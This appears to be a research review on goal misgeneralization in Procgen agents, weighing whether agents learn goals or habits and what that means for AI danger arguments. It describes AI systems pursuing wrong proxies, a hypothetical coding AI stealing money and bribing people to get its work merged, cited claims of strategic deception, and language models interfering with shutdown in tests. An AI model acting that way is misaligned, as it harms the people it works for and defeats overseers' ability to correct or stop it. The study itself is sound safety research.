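An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across their two-stage agents. After the second stage, agents valued colours and shapes that belonged only to the first target much more than similar agents that had never trained on them did.

They explain this with a model in which every colour and shape has its own value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Training on a target raises the values of its colour and shape until the object as a whole reaches a certain level. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that all values start at 0, the required level is 2, and colour and shape always rise by equal amounts:

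| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the blue diamond's values survive because training on a red cross doesn't change them. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 at the start of the second stage, because red has a value of 1. Training needs to add only one more point, which red and cross share. Red ends up stronger than it would after training on a red cross alone, and cross ends up weaker. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents.

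In the full model, some features can rise in value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Using only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicts which of two objects the agent will prefer in 79% of cases that aren't near-ties. A version that uses only the most recent target is correct in 72%. The order of the targets matters less, since a version that leaves it out does almost as well as the full model.

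So further training on a new target doesn't necessarily remove an old preference. In the simplified model, the old preference remains intact unless the agent has a reason to value the old target less. In the full model, it has such a reason when the old target appears in the maze as a worthless distraction, because going to it gets in the way of the reward. The original Procgen agents each trained on a single task, so these results don't explain how they acquired their proxies. But they suggest that an agent retrained on a new target might keep its old proxy and pursue it again when the new target is absent.

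### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, so they can't say how much an agent's preferences depend on its seed. They argue that their many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is partly right, because if seeds determined everything, a model given only the training history could not have predicted the agents' choices as well as it did. But scores fitted to each agent's own choices correctly predict new ones 90% of the time, compared with 79% for that model. Some of that gap could come from chance differences between training runs or from flaws in the model.

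There is no real conflict with the results from Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Two agents that rely on different colour channels can each have a perfectly consistent ranking:

- **Green channel:** the green line first, then the yellow gem, then the red line.
- **Red channel:** the red line first, then the yellow gem, then the green line.

Both agents would do well on the test of coherence, even though their rankings are exact opposites and differ only because of the seed. Both rankings also depend on a superficial detail, how a computer stores the colour yellow. An agent can therefore have coherent preferences that are an arbitrary result of its training run.

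Orderly choices don't show that an agent has learned a goal that a person would recognize, because a simple detector can produce them. A preference that changes with the seed may still be stable in the agent that has it, and that agent may pursue it with full skill. Predicting what a particular trained agent will do therefore requires testing that agent, preferably on several different choices.

Training ten agents with different seeds on each of Brown and Young's sequences would show how much of an agent's ranking comes from its training history and how much from chance. The same agents could then choose between a nearby object with a low score and a distant one with a high score. If the scores predicted how many extra steps an agent would take to reach the higher-scoring object, they would be closer to a measure of an outcome's value than of a visual cue's strength.

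## What the reanalyses change in the value of the cases as evidence

Later papers use the Procgen agents to support much more than the original studies claimed. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the CoinRun agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, call studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence", although they later describe the CoinRun agents as having learned directional preferences. *AI Deception* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that the agent internalizes the proxy as a "persistent, independent goal", and treats this as the bridge from opportunistic to strategic deception.

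Whether the reanalyses matter depends on what someone cites the cases for. There are at least five claims:

- A correct reward does not settle what an agent will do outside its training levels.
- An agent can keep its skills while the outcome goes wrong.
- Training gives networks internal goals.
- Those goals are coherent enough to direct planning.
- Researchers can foresee which proxy a network will learn.

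The table shows how far the cases support each claim on each of the three readings.

| Claim | Coherent wrong goal | Habit or location bias | Context-triggered goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct reward is not enough | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Skill survives a wrong outcome | Supported | Supported | Supported, in some levels |
| Training instils internal goals | Supported, if the goal is more than a useful description | Not supported | Supported for the cheese, open for the corner |
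| The goals direct planning | Not yet shown | Not supported | Not yet shown, and the target would vary |
| The proxy is foreseeable | Partly | Partly, since the simplest rule is a fair guess | Less so, since the triggers matter too |

### What holds whatever is inside the network

The argument that the reanalyses change little starts from the definitions of goal misgeneralization, which have always been behavioural. A discovery about the inside of a network can't overturn a claim about what the network does. Even if the CoinRun network contained only a constant preference for moving right, a correct reward would still have produced an agent that dodges saws and runs past the coin.

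Harm doesn't require a goal either. In one of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, an agent that learns continually earns reward by chopping down trees in a small grid. Trees grow back more slowly when few remain, so the best policy is to leave some standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once the agent was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not return once they were all gone, it wiped them out permanently. An agent that chopped any tree within reach by reflex would do the same damage as one that wanted to chop trees.

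*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this position. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β afterwards, and all other levels, before and after the shift, are non-distinguishing.

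The paper's first theorem covers training that gets within a tolerance ε of the highest possible average reward, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets that tolerance in training but, after the shift, is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best true reward.

For example, suppose that one training maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner, so α is 0.01, and that training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in 99 of every 100 mazes and falls short by at most 1 in the other. Its average shortfall is at most 0.01, which is within the 0.02 limit, so training may produce this mouse. If 90% of later mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse falls short by more than 0.5 in each of them, its average shortfall there is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

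A policy in this theorem is a set of action probabilities for each level and state. A habit that reliably took the agent to the corner by the shortest route would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. The paper's wording is sometimes stronger, and one caption describes training that continues until the agent "internalizes the correct goal", but the proof requires only policies that behave *as if* they pursued a goal.

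The paper's remedy doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings either. An adversary chooses training levels where the agent's *regret* is high, meaning that the agent gets much less reward than the best policy would. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, whether it wants the corner or merely drifts there, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the behaviour changes. In a game much like Maze I, where 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training still produced goal misgeneralization and the regret-based methods did not. But the guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it doesn't extend to situations that nobody can generate before the agent meets them.

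The two behavioural claims survive, but they are the least surprising of the five. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare their result to image classifiers' reliance on unreliable features that happen to work in training. In the games, however, the behaviour that persists after the change can be a long sequence of skilful moves, not just a wrong label.

After the reanalyses, even these modest claims rest mostly on two of the four games, CoinRun and Maze I. The other two are weaker evidence. In Maze II, neither choice was wrong by the training reward, and shrinking the image often hid the line from the agent. In Keys and Chests, the agent may have collected useless keys without losing much reward.

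### Foreseeing the proxy

Under ordinary training, the share of revealing levels needed to prevent misgeneralization varies considerably between games. In CoinRun, 2% prevented most of the failures. In the games built for the minimax-regret study, the share was about 10% when the cheese was usually in a corner and in a version of Keys and Chests, but only 1% when the cheese usually sat on a dish. The theorem establishes that misgeneralization is possible, but it doesn't predict these differences because it leaves out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some rules over others.

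Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They can identify cases where training could produce either the intended goal or another one, but they cannot predict which it will produce. In one of their games, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points but protect against monsters. They trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this one went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. The rules that fitted its training ranged from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields while there are monsters", and its behaviour fell somewhere between the two, at a point nobody could have predicted from the range alone.

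Still, researchers have had some success at guessing how agents will fail. Matthew Barnett proposed Keys and Chests in 2019 as an environment for showing misalignment, and Maze I follows an earlier idea of Evan Hubinger's. When others later trained agents in these environments, the agents failed roughly as expected. But the levels were designed to produce these failures, and Shah and colleagues point out that such examples provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice.

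*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a more general rule of thumb, that policies can be expected to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, all else being equal. This doesn't help to predict what agents learn in CoinRun, where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. In the mazes with cheese somewhere in a block near the corner, the rule predicts that agents will learn to seek the cheese, because the mouse was always at the cheese when it earned a reward but not always at the exact corner. Yet the agents kept relying on location until the block was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. All else was evidently not equal, probably because location was easier to learn.

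It is easiest to predict how agents will generalize if they learn habits, because a forecaster can look for the simplest rule that would have earned the reward. If agents have several goals and context decides which one they pursue, the forecaster has to predict the cues that trigger each goal as well as the goals themselves. Chance also limits any forecast based on the reward alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all learned to reach a yellow line, but some later preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem.

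Brown and Young have come closest to forecasting agents' preferences, and they did it by studying many trained agents. Their model describes 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights, using a single set of 57 fitted numbers. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one target, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. This result holds for one type of maze, network and training algorithm, and forecasting the preferences of a very different system would presumably require training a similar collection of agents first.

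### The argument for special danger

If nobody can be sure which proxy an agent will learn, it matters how bad the consequences could be. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states". The reanalyses matter most for this argument, because it includes the prediction that the agent will find whatever means serve its goal in situations nobody has seen.

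Shah and colleagues illustrate the prediction with a story that they call quite implausible in its details. A company trains an AI system to write software, and the system's goal becomes getting people to click the "merge" button on its work. During training, the best way to get those clicks is to write useful code. Later the system understands the world better and realizes it could steal money and bribe people to click. Its training never rewarded bribery, so it would take this step only because it pursues an outcome and looks for ways to reach it. A system that had only learned a habit of writing code that people tend to merge would keep writing code.

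In this story, all the damage comes from combining a goal with new knowledge, which is the flexibility that Abel and Ho expect of goals. So evidence that an agent has only a habit removes the main reason to expect this kind of surprise from it. The habit can still do harm, as the lost trees show, but the harm will look like more of what the agent already does.

Ngo and colleagues make the difference precise by saying that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for estimating the current state, predicting where actions lead and predicting reward. It simulates many sequences of actions and refines its plan towards those with the most predicted reward. If the reward model is consistently wrong in some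 way, improving the predictions of where actions lead, which normally improves generalization, will make the agent less clumsy but also better at reaching the wrong outcome.

Part of this also applies to habits, since greater skill makes failures more frequent in agents that act from habit as well as in planners. A CoinRun agent that got better at avoiding saws would survive longer and run past more coins. But its better eyesight would not lead it to a new route when the way to the right was blocked, whereas a planner's better predictions might.

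If the CoinRun agent learned a habit rather than a goal, that would weaken some versions of the danger argument more than others. Ngo and colleagues take no firm stance on how far existing networks have internally represented goals. They argue that such goals will become much more common as developers design systems that can plan. They use the Procgen agents only as an illustration, so losing that example would leave their premises intact. Pierucci and colleagues cite the agents as evidence that such goals already emerge, so a habit would weaken their argument more.

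*AI Deception* compares a student who copies homework for a good grade with one who has made "getting an A+" a goal and cheats in the final exam. The second student finds a new method when the situation changes. None of the Procgen agents has been shown to do this. Their proxies persist in new levels without any reward, but the networks had stopped learning by then, so a habit would have persisted too.

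The danger argument requires a single network with both a wrong goal and the ability to plan for it, but so far the evidence for the two comes from different networks. The Sokoban network plans, but towards the outcome its designers wanted. The maze network often goes to the wrong place, but nobody has found a plan inside it or a signal for the corner. The Sokoban results make the combination more plausible, since ordinary training produced planning without a built-in planner, but it remains an extrapolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that there is still too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities and propensities of current AI would scale to a loss of control.

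The danger is harder to assess if several goals compete. Ngo and colleagues accept that one policy may learn both aligned and misaligned goals, and that with luck the aligned ones will prevent serious misbehaviour. The maze network did learn to seek cheese, but someone who tested it only in mazes with the cheese near the corner would have concluded that it had learned exactly what its designers intended. Ngo and colleagues also doubt that good goals would reliably restrain an agent. Their example is again an agent that searches for ways to achieve its goals, which here are to be honest and to make money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably turn up some that it counts as honest and we don't.

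Research on language models also raises doubt about whether capable systems fail coherently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias (consistently making the same mistake) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). The share due to variance rose as models spent longer reasoning or taking actions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

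Their measure also can't settle the dispute over the Procgen agents. An agent that ran past the coin in every attempt would have almost no variance in its errors, whether it was trying to reach the end of the level or had a habit of moving right. So the consistent failure that the danger argument would lead us to expect could also come from a habit.

### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule shows why so many recorded runs settle so little. After an observation E, the odds of a goal against a habit are

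P(goal | E) / P(habit | E) = [P(goal) / P(habit)] × [P(E | goal) / P(E | habit)]

so an observation changes the odds only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose that someone starts out undecided about a CoinRun agent, with 50% on each. All the probabilities below are invented, and each row starts again from 50%.

| Observation | Probability if it has a goal | Probability if it has a habit | Resulting probability of a goal |
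|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end of an ordinary level | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Turns back to find steps over a barrier | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Keeps pressing against the barrier | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Takes a workable route to a new place after an edit to its supposed target signal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |

The ordinary run doesn't change the probability that the agent has a goal, and neither would a thousand such runs. In practice the run's two probabilities would never be exactly equal. If each run favoured a goal by a factor of 1.01, a hundred independent runs would raise the probability of a goal from 50% to 73%, but if the true factor were 0.99, they would lower it to 27%. Nobody knows the run's two probabilities to within 1%, so even a large number of ordinary runs can't support either conclusion.

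The two rows about the barrier are lopsided because a failure to turn back may only reflect a lack of skill.

The retargeting row is easy to misread if "goal" doesn't mean the same thing throughout. Mini and colleagues moved the mouse by editing a signal in the maze network that follows the cheese, which supports the hypothesis that the network has the cheese as a target. The result is about equally likely whether or not the network has the *corner* as a goal, so it doesn't change the odds of that hypothesis.

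The word "goal" can also cover several hypotheses. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one third to each of three possibilities: the agent has the goal of reaching the end wall, it has the goal of getting as far right as possible, or it has a habit of moving right. The agent then runs through the permeable wall, which has a probability of 0.02 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under each of the others. The probability of the first hypothesis falls to about 1%, and the other two rise to about 49% each. The probability that the agent has one of the two goals falls from 67% to 51%, but the test does not help distinguish the goal of getting as far right as possible from the habit.

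A similar inference from behaviour to goals has been disputed in language models. In a test environment designed by Palisade Research, some models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, which raised the question of whether survival was one of their goals. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, traces the behaviour to unclear instructions. The models had to finish a task and also allow the shutdown, but it was unclear which took priority. A model whose only goal was to finish its task might act the same way as one with a goal of surviving, so the behaviour alone favoured neither explanation. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, all three models tested complied in every run, even after learning that they would be wiped and replaced. That result is unlikely if a model has a strong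 survival drive and likely if the instructions were the problem, so it lowers the probability of self-preservation without ruling it out. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models, also links the behaviour to unfinished tasks and reports that it varied with the model and the wording. The DeepMind reanalysis doesn't refute the danger argument, because a model that works around an interruption to finish its task is already using its abilities against an obstacle, which is more than anyone has shown the CoinRun agent to do.
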